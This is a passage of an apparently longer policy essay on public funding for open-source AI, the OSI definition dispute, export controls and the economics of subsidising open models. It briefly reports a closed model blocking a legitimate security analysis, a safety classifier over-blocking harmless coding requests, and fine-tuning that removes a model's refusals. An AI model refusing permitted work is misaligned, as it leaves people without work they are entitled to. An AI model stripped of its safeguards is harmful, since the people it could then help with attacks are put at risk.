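# Public funding for open-source AI, research freedom and the regulation of frontier models

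## The question and the degrees of openness

Open-source AI is the software, data and trained models that anyone may download, use, alter and pass on. Governments pay for some of it, chiefly to serve scientists and smaller firms. Many of the same governments regulate, or are considering regulating, frontier models, which are the most capable models of their time or close to it. Their concern is that a model that writes good code can also help someone break into a hospital's network. Both policies affect university researchers, who depend on models whose inner workings they can examine and who work under export and safety rules that may come to cover those models.

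The United States has recently done several of these things at once. In 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much university research, put $75 million, alongside $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia, into models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is to release with their training data and code. On 12 June 2026 an export-control order led Anthropic to shut off two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which customers could use only through hosted services; the government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In August the White House briefed companies on a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release, which does not cover open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

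It is odd that the government cut off models their developer could switch off the same day but left alone models that nobody can recall. Whether these decisions contradict each other or concern different things depends on what a developer hands over when it releases a model.

### Weights, training, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model is a very large arithmetic function. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. We can write the model as *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the text so far and *w* is the full list of weights, from tens of millions in a small model to a trillion or more in the largest. The code for *f* is short, and developers have published many versions of it, but the difference between a capable model and a useless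 one is almost entirely in the values of *w*.

Training is the search for a good *w*. The developer starts with random numbers, runs text through the model, measures how far its predictions were from the actual next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this over trillions of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per word-piece, so a model with seven billion weights trained on two trillion word-pieces needs roughly 8 × 10²² operations. That total, the training compute, accounts for much of the expense of a frontier model. The finished weights in this example, at two bytes each, take up 14 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick.

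Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from a finished *w* instead of random numbers and uses a small set of examples instead of a large part of the internet. Ten million word-pieces are plenty for many purposes, and by the same rule, training on them takes 1/200,000 of the original computation. A chemist can afford that, and so can someone who wants to train away the refusals that the developer put in. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident while tuning it for something harmless, and that standard tests often miss the change.

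Distillation doesn't require access to the weights *w*. Someone sends many inputs to a model, collects the outputs, and trains another model until it produces similar ones. The copy is usually weaker and narrower. Still, a developer that keeps its weights secret but sells its model's outputs is also selling training material, so secrecy protects the model somewhat less than it seems to.

### From hosted service to full openness

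The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* describes a spectrum from closed to fully open models, with open-weight models in between. Customers use closed models through an app or a programming interface, and the models run on the developer's machines. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Structured access, in which approved people use a model under set conditions and never receive the weights, belongs near the closed end.

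| Form of release | Query | Inspect the internals | Retrain | Reproduce from scratch | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Yes, within the provider's rules | No | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning on its own machines | No | The whole model, for everyone, at once |
| Structured access | Yes, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Only if the agreement allows it | Only if the agreement allows it | No | One user's approval, or the whole model |
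| Open weights | Yes, on one's own machines | Yes | Yes | No | Support and future versions, but no copy that is already out |
| Full openness | Yes, on one's own machines | Yes | Yes, also from intermediate stages | Yes, given enough computing power | Support and future versions, but no copy that is already out |

Researchers who use a hosted service face refusals, and the system they are studying can also change. When Fable 5 came back in July 2026, Anthropic had put a new safety classifier in front of it, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The service passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. The company acknowledged that the new classifier would block harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one. A group that measured Fable 5's programming in the second week of June and again in July would have measured two different systems,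 and nobody outside the company could rerun the June one.

Mythos 5 is a case of structured access. It has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The same underlying model can therefore appear in two places in the table. Openness depends on the terms on which people get a model, and a developer can loosen those terms much more easily than it can tighten them.

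A laboratory with *w* on its own disk can record what each layer computes, alter a few weights and watch the effect, or remove the safeguards to study them. It can also work on material that a hosted model refuses to process. Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, needed to do this in 2026 after an agent running on OpenAI models got into part of its systems. According to the American Action Forum, Hugging Face first used a closed model to analyse the attack, but the model blocked the work. The company then turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, which also let it keep sensitive data in-house.

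The developer of an open-weight model has little control over how it is used beyond the terms of the licence. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it.

Open weights don't show how a model was trained. A model that scores well on a chemistry exam may have learned some chemistry, or the exam may have been in its training text. Inspecting the weights is a poor way to find out which, but someone with the training data can search it for the exam. Scientists want fully open models for questions like this, and the usual example is Ai2's Olmo family. According to the forum post *Ai2 and fully Open AI models*, Olmo comes with its training data, training code, recipes, evaluations and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from successive stages of training. Researchers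 can use the checkpoints to study when an ability appeared. Ai2 describes research without weights, data and methods as the study of a "black box". But reproducing a model costs about as much as making it did, and according to the NSF, the cost of powerful models has outgrown the budgets of university laboratories. Most of these laboratories benefit from the right to reproduce a model mainly because better-equipped groups can do the reproducing.

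### The quarrel over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To qualify, a system must come with terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Because people need the system's components to exercise these freedoms, the developer must also supply the "preferred form" for making changes. This consists of the weights and other parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

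How much of the training data a developer must share depends on the law. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* requires developers to share any data that others may legally copy and reshare, and to say where to get data that people can view in public or buy. Developers must describe data they cannot share, such as patient records, in enough detail that a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The OSI does not treat these results as certificates, but they show roughly what the definition requires in practice. The OSI also calls weights "open source" only if they come with code and data information, so the weights of most open-weight models do not qualify.

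Critics immediately objected that a developer could withhold training data and still earn the label. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that training data is a neural network's source code because it programs the model. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, objected on scientific grounds that the public cannot reproduce a system without its training data. Kühn also criticized how the OSI drafted the definition. The OSI had seen no point in a definition that no existing system could meet, and Kühn thought this gave too much weight to companies that stood to gain from the label. Kühn was much less sure about the remedy, and guessed that it would take at least a decade to find out where to draw the line.

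The OSI replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the raw data. Volunteers in the drafting process judged the code for training and data processing more important for making modifications. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* describes how privacy law, copyright, patents and secrets complicate the international distribution of large datasets. The OSI also argues that a rule requiring the release of every dataset would limit open-source AI to the little data that anyone can lawfully republish, while closed competitors continued to train on the rest.

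Source code does two jobs, and I think most of the disagreement comes from running them together.

Programmers edit source code to change what a program does, and outsiders read the same code to check what it does. With a trained model, the weights and code are enough for most editing, but checking often requires the data too. A funder that wants to support science therefore has good reason to side with Schneier and Kühn wherever the law permits release. A regulator worried about misuse can ignore the dispute because, as Özcan and colleagues observe, the weights are what someone needs to repurpose a model, whatever its label.

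The matter is still unsettled. In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a developer in the Debian software project, proposed in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) that models without their original training data fail the project's guidelines, but later withdrew the proposal. The original open-source definition was mainly based on those guidelines. Bruce Perens, who wrote that definition, and Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, told FOSS Force (2025) that after a year they still opposed the version from the Open Source Initiative (OSI). The OSI plans a new one. Brock would define openness separately for software, data, models and weights. This is probably the most practical idea to come out of the dispute, since anyone who uses the word "open" would have to specify which of these they mean.

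### Tools and models

An open-source AI tool is freely licensed software for building, running, testing or studying AI. Examples include PyTorch, a library that carries out the arithmetic of training, and Inspect, an evaluation harness from the UK's AI Security Institute that gives a model a set of tasks and scores its answers. Neither includes a trained model. Someone who downloads PyTorch still needs data, computing power and considerable skill to produce a model that could pose a risk.

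Someone who downloads a model already has its abilities, and how much that matters depends on the model. Anyone can download Pythia, a research family from the non-profit EleutherAI that has at most 12 billion weights and is years behind the frontier. Anyone can also download Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists it among the capable open-weight models and cites a July 2026 estimate by the AI Security Institute that the leading models of this kind trail the best closed ones in cyber capability by only four to seven months. Even among the ten most popular open-weight text models of mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times as large as others.

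Datasets are hard to classify as either tools or models. Dolma, the text collection that Ai2 assembled for Olmo, does nothing by itself, but it contributes to whatever abilities Olmo has, and a collection of dangerous biology would call for some of the caution that people apply to models. Software that steers a model through long tasks is also hard to classify, because a good version can make the same weights more capable. These cases make the distinction between tools and models less clear, but it still holds. A law or grant programme for "open-source AI", with no further description, would cover both PyTorch and Kimi K3, which hardly anyone views the same way.

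### Funding, restricting and protecting

Policy on AI openness involves at least three decisions: what the public should pay for, which models or releases the state should restrict, and what researchers may do without state interference. People often argue as though these were a single choice for or against openness.

Supporting public funding for open-source AI does not settle whether to restrict it. A government can consistently fund evaluation harnesses and small, fully open models while forbidding the release of weights above some level of capability. Someone who opposes restriction may also oppose funding, believing that companies already give away plenty of good weights and that the state should neither subsidise nor forbid them. The exemption in the August review scheme left open models alone but provided no funding. Protecting research freedom is a further question. A state could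 guarantee a scholar's right to publish a paper on how safeguards fail and still deny that the right extends to posting the weights of the model used in the experiments.

The separation has limits. Some people think research freedom includes a claim to the means of research, and on that view a state that protects scientists' freedom has already agreed to pay for some of those means. Funding and restriction can also apply to the same model. They have not in the American cases, where the NSF funds fully open models and the June order restricted closed ones. But Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering including open-weight models in the review. If a publicly funded, fully open model ever reached the capability at which the government would hold back a closed one, the grant, the restriction and the researchers' claim to publish would all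 concern the same weights.

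## Open AI as a public good: the case for paying for it

Supporters of public money for open AI mostly rely on an old economic argument that private firms supply too few public goods. A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep other people from using it. Street lighting comes close to being both.

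### Which parts of AI qualify

Weights are non-rival. If a thousand laboratories have already downloaded Olmo, the next one gets the same file and uses only a little of the host's bandwidth. The same is true of PyTorch's code and the text in Dolma. The owner can still choose to exclude people. Anthropic could let everyone copy the weights of Fable 5 and still have them, but it keeps them and charges for access. Economists call something that many people can share, but that an owner can restrict, a club good. Releasing the weights makes them a public good because the owner can no longer keep people from using them.

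Computing power is a private good, because a processor that is busy with one person's request is not available for another's, and its owner can turn away anyone who doesn't pay. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, class frontier models as "impure public goods" or club goods because people need computing power and energy to use them. They compare the situation to a library with free books and a catalogue so large that readers have to hire a guide. A small model that runs on a laptop is close to a pure public good. A model with a trillion weights needs a rack of expensive processors, so most people will use it by paying a company that hosts it.

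The United Nations has a stricter definition: "digital public goods" must be open, meet safeguards against harm and help with development goals. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined how this standard applies to AI. At the time, the alliance had not certified any AI systems. The economic argument doesn't depend on that standard, but a ministry that pays only for weights will mainly help people who already have the processors and skills to run them.

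### The argument for a subsidy

The argument has three premises:

1. Open AI brings benefits that its maker cannot charge for.
2. Firms have too little reason to produce benefits they cannot charge for, so markets supply less open AI than would be worth its cost.
3. Public money can bring about some of the missing supply for less than that supply is worth.

Hardly anyone disputes that open AI has unpriced benefits, but their size is hard to establish. In the best-known attempt to measure such benefits for ordinary open-source software, a 2024 Harvard working paper, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated that the software was worth $8.8 trillion to the companies using it. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, explains that they took the widely used packages that existed at the end of 2020 and used a standard model of programming costs to estimate that rewriting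 them all once would cost $4.15 billion. They then multiplied the cost of each package by the number of companies using it, as if every company had to write its own copy, which in effect multiplied the total by about 2,100. Companies were already spending $3.4 trillion a year on software, so they concluded that without open source companies would spend about 3.5 times as much.

Whitacre objects that most companies would not write their own copies. Instead, somebody would write each package once and sell it. Hoffmann and colleagues worked out that case too, in an appendix, and got $177 million. That number is also hard to take literally, since it is a small fraction of what it would cost to write the code once, which a seller would need to recover. But a valuation that can change by four orders of magnitude when one assumption changes is a weak basis for a budget.

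Any valuation based on the cost of rewriting code has a further problem. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) considers whether coding agents will make it cheap for companies to build their own tools. If they do, the replacement cost of open software will fall steeply, while the software remains as useful as before. Users would still have to choose, check and maintain the code, and a count of lines misses most of that work.

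Total value is also the wrong quantity for deciding on a subsidy, because a ministry needs to know what another million would add. Most of the software in these estimates was developed without ministry funding. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues, 2024) describes private companies as the largest funders of open source, with $37.8 billion from American companies in 2019 alone. It also cites a European estimate that €1 billion of company investment in 2018 added €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU's economic output. That is a large return, but on private money, and Osborne and colleagues warn that it is difficult to attribute growth to open source in this way.

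### The $24.8 billion estimate

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the corresponding figure for AI models. Nagle, who also worked on the software estimate, is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source. The American Action Forum cites the figure as a potential saving for consumers and businesses.

Nagle and Yue used data from OpenRouter, which developers use to send requests to hundreds of open and closed models. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. In the summer of 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the text on the service and took about 96% of the revenue. Open models cost roughly a sixth as much and scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science questions.

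For each closed model in use in a given week from June to August, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model with a higher benchmark score and a lower price. Where they found one, they calculated what users would have spent if all the closed model's traffic had gone to it. Spending would have fallen by between 57% and 80%, depending on the benchmark and how they chose among several candidates, with a median of 70.6%. They then assumed that the rest of the market resembled OpenRouter. They extrapolated a 2025 market of $35.1 billion from a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies, which made the median saving $24.8 billion. Other ways of sizing the market and choosing replacements gave savings between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

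The calculation is based only on price and test scores. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may have had other reasons for staying, such as avoiding the work of adapting their systems to a new model, wanting an established supplier they can hold liable, or valuing qualities that benchmarks don't measure. Customers could also have saved some of the money by switching to a newer, cheaper closed model.

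Even if the figure is right, it supports a subsidy less than it seems to. The open models in the calculation already existed, and if customers overlooked them out of habit or ignorance, a government could publish independent test results instead of paying for models. Much of the saving would also be a transfer. Where closed models sell for more than they cost to run, developers lose most of what customers save, and society gains only from the additional use that lower prices bring.

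Nagle and Yue also ran the calculation in reverse, which is more useful here. They estimated that users of open models would pay $350 million to $1.23 billion a year across the market if those models disappeared and users had to move to the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. This leaves out research, fine-tuning and use on people's own machines, and Nagle and Yue think these wider benefits may exceed the value they measured. The estimate is still the closest thing we have to a measure of the value open models already provided to paying users in 2025, and it is between a seventieth and a twentieth of the headline figure.

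### Whether markets supply too little

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points out that a public good need not come from the state. Open-source software is the standard example of a privately supplied public good. Companies release models too, so the claim that markets fall short needs evidence about why they release them and what they hold back.

*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face and the models' documentation to study why companies release open models. In its model of the market, owners decide how open to make each release and outside developers decide what to build on. Jamison and Yu found that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate cost. They attribute the rest to later gains, because owners learn from what outsiders do with one model how to improve the next. They inferred these gains from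 companies' behaviour, assuming that the companies chose sensibly. A motive that the market model leaves out, such as the wish to weaken a competitor, would probably be counted as a long-run gain.

If they are right, companies have a private reason to release weights, but it doesn't extend to everything the public would benefit from. An owner can learn from outsiders who have only the weights, while releasing the training data and the record of failed experiments would mostly help competitors. Consistent with this, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The private reason can also disappear. Tan and colleagues note that a company such as Meta can stop releasing models, or attach stricter licences, whenever it likes.

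Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* argues that American open models are scarce because releasing them lacks business value. The author helped write Ai2's submission to the White House and so has a stake, but the claim is consistent with Jamison and Yu's estimate of the short-run returns. The shortage is therefore clearest for training data, methods and negative results, and doubtful for weights, at least while Chinese companies keep publishing them.

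### What shared experiments save

Ai2 bases its case for public money largely on those methods and negative results. Its *Open by design* (2026) puts exploratory work at 82% of a training effort "in some cases", and argues that other laboratories can avoid repeating costly experiments if Ai2 documents the lessons.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measures the environmental impact of the Olmo 3 models. Building them took 8.34 million GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor), excluding the generation of artificial training data. The final training runs used 1.49 million. The other 6.85 million, or 82%, went to failed runs, searches for good settings, and ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one ingredient to see whether it matters. That share was 68.5% for the initial training on large amounts of text and above 90% for every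 later stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) prices processors at $2 an hour. At that rate, the 6.85 million hours cost about $13.7 million and the final runs about $3 million.

Companies show a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the research computing budget at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that final runs accounted for between 0.9% and 15.5% of the computing used for each part of the speech model Moshi.

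Exploration accounts for most of the cost, but the 82% figure measures Ai2's own spending, and nobody has measured how much its publications save others. A laboratory with different data or a different design has to repeat some of the work. In the Moshi project, failed runs and ablations each made up only about a tenth of development computing, and those are probably the easiest experiments for an outsider to skip. Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax's figures fit that idea, but Z.ai's don't. Ai2's staff had complete records of the earlier Olmo models, yet the exploratory share rose from about 50% to 82% because they had added new stages of training that each needed their own experiments.

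A hypothetical example shows when a subsidy is worthwhile. Five university laboratories each want to train a chemistry model. Each would spend $8 million on experiments and $2 million on a final run, for a total of $50 million. Now suppose one laboratory publishes its data, code and experimental records, at an extra cost of $1 million, and this lets the other four skip half of their experiments. The first laboratory then spends $11 million and the others $6 million each, for a total of $35 million. Publishing saves the group $15 million but leaves the first laboratory $1 million worse off, so it may well not publish unless someone pays it to.

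Let *n* be the number of other laboratories that would have repeated the experiments, *E* the amount each would have spent on them, *s* the share they can skip, and *a* the chance that nobody would have published equivalent results without the grant. Counting only saved experiments, a grant of *G* pays when

*a* × *n* × *s* × *E* > *G*.

The table compares a $1 million grant for publishing experiments that a laboratory is running anyway with an $11 million grant for a whole programme that would not otherwise exist. *E* is $8 million throughout.

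| Invented case | *n* | *s* | *a* | Expected saving ($m) | Grant ($m) | Net ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish existing work | 4 | 50% | 100% | 16 | 1 | +15 |
| Publish existing work, though someone else very probably would have | 4 | 50% | 10% | 1.6 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Fund the whole programme | 4 | 50% | 100% | 16 | 11 | +5 |
| Fund the whole programme, but others can skip little | 4 | 20% | 100% | 6.4 | 11 | −4.6 |
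| Fund the whole programme, with an even chance that a company publishes the same | 4 | 50% | 50% | 8 | 11 | −3 |
| Fund the whole programme, but only one laboratory starts before the methods are out of date | 1 | 50% | 100% | 4 | 11 | −7 |

The small grant pays for itself even on pessimistic assumptions, but it is available only where someone else has already paid for the experiments. For the large grant to pay for itself, nearly everything must go well, unless the model itself is worth a lot to chemists, a value the table does not include. Laboratories would probably spend their savings on other experiments rather than return them, so the public would get its return as additional research.

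### Paying for what would exist anyway

The term *a* is additionality, the part of a subsidised result that would not have existed without the subsidy. It looks low for general-purpose open-weight models. Every heavily used model in Nagle and Yue's data, open or closed, came from a company. According to the American Action Forum, developers have built more than 113,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Another open-weight chatbot, built at public expense, would add little to what companies already release.

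Fully open models are a better candidate for public funding, because companies rarely release their training data. Datasets may be better still. Tan and colleagues write that uncertainty about copyright makes laboratories reluctant to share data, and that most successful language models have concentrated on English and a few other well-documented languages. A public body that clears the rights to a large dataset in a neglected language is probably doing something no company would have done.

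Well-known tools such as PyTorch have corporate sponsors, but their funding is uneven. The discovery in 2021 of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library, drew attention to how much commercial software depends on volunteers. Each company that uses such a library has an incentive to let others pay for its upkeep.

There is little direct evidence of what public grants add. Osborne and colleagues report that most research on open-source funding is correlational and that nobody has yet run a randomised trial. For example, among the thousand most downloaded packages in two programming languages, the better-funded ones follow better security practices, but well-run projects may be better at attracting money. Grants can also discourage volunteers, some of whom lose interest once others are paid a salary for the same work.

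### Models that age within months

Nagle and Yue found that in the first half of 2025 open models took an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed model on the graduate science test, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. This is good for users, but it means that any particular model soon has better competitors. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures (2016)* values publicly funded software by what users would have paid for a commercial equivalent. In its example, a program saves each user about €2,000 a year and becomes obsolete after five years, so it is worth €10,000 per user before discounting. A model that saved each user the same amount per year but lasted only one year would be worth a fifth as much.

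Scientists can reply that some models are useful to them as objects of study, and that an old model with complete records, such as Pythia, can be more useful for this than a new one without them. This argument holds only for questions whose answers carry over to newer systems. Interconnects warns that academics could end up with plenty of computing power but only models that no longer behave like those at the frontier.

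Tools last longer because their maintainers can update them piece by piece, and a grant for upkeep extends the life of everything people have built on them. Text datasets also stay useful for a long time, although the methods for filtering and mixing them change quickly.

### Rivals who use the results for free

American taxpayers are covering about half the cost of Ai2's current programme, and a laboratory in Shanghai can download the results as easily as one in Seattle. Weights are non-rival, so the copy in Shanghai takes nothing away from Seattle, but savings made abroad don't count towards the funding country's return. If two of the four laboratories that benefit in the invented example are abroad, the domestic saving from the whole-programme grant falls from $16 million to $8 million. The country that pays the $11 million then loses money on the grant, though the world as a whole still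 gains. Governments usually deal with this by sharing the cost.

Sharing costs won't satisfy a government that cares about its lead over another country, since on that view every foreign benefit is a loss. This objection is strongest for large models, which foreign companies can put straight into products, and weak for tools that the whole world already uses and helps to maintain. American companies also use foreign models for free. The American Action Forum reports that open models, some of them Chinese, handle about a quarter of AT&T's AI workload, and that the company expects this share to reach 80%. If cost were the only concern, Washington could let Chinese companies keep paying for such models, but it worries about depending on them.

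Domestic competitors benefit as well. Tan and colleagues complain that volunteers' datasets, tools and evaluations end up strengthening the closed laboratories. That is awkward for a programme meant to counterbalance those laboratories, but the public-good argument still holds because the laboratories' customers gain too. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, has the opposite worry, according to Stout: free weights discourage investment in frontier models. Stout replies that Ball cannot claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment it needs. Both could be true if a lead is valuable but lasts only a few months. Even so, the evidence from 2025 favours Stout, because closed models kept nearly all the revenue on OpenRouter even though users could easily switch to much cheaper competitors.

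### Officials who pick winners

Officials can choose which tools to fund by looking at what people already use. They can also keep the list short, because Hoffmann and colleagues estimate in *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024) that about 3,000 programmers created 96% of the value of open-source code in use. Funders still make mistakes. Osborne and colleagues found that the few research grants that cover scientific software tend to favour new features over maintenance. When the French government gave €32 million to scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the grant's aims initially fitted poorly with the maintainers' needs, although the project eventually became more stable.

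Officials have to choose which large model to fund before anyone knows whether it will be good. They can concentrate the money and risk backing the wrong team, or spread it, as European funders did when they supported separate models for many languages. Tan and colleagues conclude that this left no single project with enough computing power for a frontier model.

Subsidising users avoids that choice but may not help them. In the theoretical model of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models (2025)*, a small subsidy for model use can benefit everyone. It can also lead the established developer to make its model less open and raise its fee by more than the subsidy, which leaves users worse off even before counting the public cost. A grant that requires publication at least ensures that the result is open.

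The choice is hardest at the frontier. Jamison and Yu cite research by Habibi suggesting that companies have less incentive to release a model the closer it is to the state of the art, so public funding may be most likely to produce releases there that would not otherwise happen. Frontier models also cost the most. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing at about $5 billion, roughly 33 times what the NSF and Nvidia together committed to Ai2. Releasing a frontier model also raises the most serious security concerns.

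## What public programmes have built

Governments have spent most of their money for open AI on projects well below the frontier. They fund software, computing power, data and whole models, usually with tens of millions or the low hundreds of millions of dollars. South Korea plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from 2027, after the companies in its existing programme told officials that competing at the frontier would require investment on that scale.

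### The American plan

According to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), startups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, organisations with sensitive data can run them in-house, and academics need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The White House also sees geopolitical value in open models because American ones could become standards abroad. But the plan leaves the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and limits the government to creating a supportive environment.

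The plan then lists five actions. Agencies should help create a financial market for computing power, so that a university can buy processor time without signing a multi-year contract. They should bring more companies into the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing and data for researchers, and build a permanent operation to run it. They should also write a new research strategy and encourage small businesses to adopt open models. None of these actions pays anyone to build a model. Interconnects pointed out on the day the plan appeared that if the government spreads a big pool of computing power across all of academia, no single place has enough to train a strong model.

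The NSF announced its award to Ai2 a month later, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it put the plan into practice. But the project's proposal predates the administration that wrote the plan. The NSF numbers proposals by fiscal year, and this one, 2413244, dates from fiscal 2024.

In August 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the Black Hat security conference that the administration wanted to make American open-source AI competitive and "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. He said officials were looking for ways to promote it, and argued that conventional regulation would stifle the industry and be outdated within 48 hours. On the same day the White House told developers that open models were exempt from its voluntary review, which lets the government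 examine other models for up to 30 days before their wider release. Nextgov noted that the exemption leaves open how the administration will assess the security risks of the open models it wants to promote.

### Software and evaluation tools

Britain's main contribution to open AI is Inspect, an evaluation harness that the AI Security Institute built for its own testing. The institute released it in May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code. An evaluation in Inspect specifies the tasks, the scoring and a "solver", which is the procedure the model follows and the tools it may use. A laboratory can keep all three the same and change only the model, whether that is a closed model reached over the internet or a set of weights on its own machines. Someone who doubts a published result can therefore rerun the test, provided the tasks are public too.

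Inspect is useful both to a government checking a frontier model and to a student checking a small one. The institute funds the work as part of its operations, so there is no separate grant to compare with the result.

The American plan also calls for agencies to publish guidelines for testing AI systems, fund testbeds through the Department of Energy and the NSF, and convene federal agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare evaluation methods. Elsewhere, tools have come from projects with another main purpose. For example, the Swiss university EPFL has released MeditronFO, an open framework for building medical language models.

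### Computing power

NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies, universities and companies contribute processor time, models, data and software, and researchers apply to use them. The NSF counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners so far. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states.

In September 2026 the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award pays for a single national portal, user support, training and coordination. Participating agencies, universities and companies still have to supply the processors. Bruch describes the purpose as advancing "open, independent foundational research", a much looser commitment than Ai2's promise to release weights, data and code.

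The NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs on 4 August 2026. State and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies are to set up the hubs together. The NSF was only inviting proposals in August, so there are no results yet. Some states also have their own plans. For example, California's 2025 law on frontier models calls for a public computing cluster.

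A rough calculation illustrates Interconnects's concern. If the NSF spent all $100 million on rented processors at $2 an hour, the price used for Olmo 3, it would buy 50 million hours, enough for one laboratory to repeat the whole development of Olmo 3 six times. Divided equally among 900 teams, that is about 55,000 hours each, less than 1% of what Olmo 3 took. If each processor sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a team could carry out roughly 8 × 10²² operations, enough for one final training run of a model with seven billion weights on two trillion word-pieces, but not for the experiments that should come first.

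Most of the 900 teams don't want to train a language model from scratch, and a materials scientist could do a lot with 55,000 hours. Spreading computing power widely is a sensible way to support science that uses AI, but it won't produce open models for those scientists to use.

The money for AI is not necessarily new, either. In July 2026 Kratsios told a House committee that overall federal funding for science would fall in 2027, while the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The $5 billion is to come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies. Lawmakers also asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up, and Kratsios said he did not know the details. Some researchers could get better access to processors but have no grants to pay the students who would use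 them.

Kovac also reports a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which proposals to fund. Thousands of scientists have objected. Kratsios says that fewer proposals now aim at groundbreaking ideas and that NSF awards will still depend on merit. The rule would matter a lot for open-source AI, where officials must already choose large projects with little evidence.

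### Data

One NSF programme supports national data systems for AI-driven research, and another aims to make existing scientific datasets more useful. The Action Plan would also attach conditions to ordinary grants. Reviewers would consider which datasets applicants had released from earlier work, and federally funded researchers would have to disclose non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets that AI models used in their research. Conditions like these cost the government little, although researchers still have to clean and document the data.

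Much of the open data from public programmes has come from projects to build models. Ai2 released nine datasets with Molmo 2, a model that handles images and video. The datasets cover tasks such as describing videos in detail and tracking objects through them. In Europe, the OpenEuroLLM consortium has published a catalogue of the text used to train its first model, Prelude 9B.

Prelude also shows how public work accumulates. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the model's training text includes Olmo-mix from Ai2, Nemotron-CC from Nvidia, and HPLT 3.0 from an earlier European project. The design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3. Using American and Chinese releases saved the project work, and it has published its own data and code for the next group.

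South Korea expects to spend 800 billion won (about $590 million) on training data for its frontier project, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. That is almost four times the whole Ai2 award. Sellers of data seldom let the buyer republish it, so a model trained on purchased data could have open weights but would probably not be fully open.

### Ai2's models

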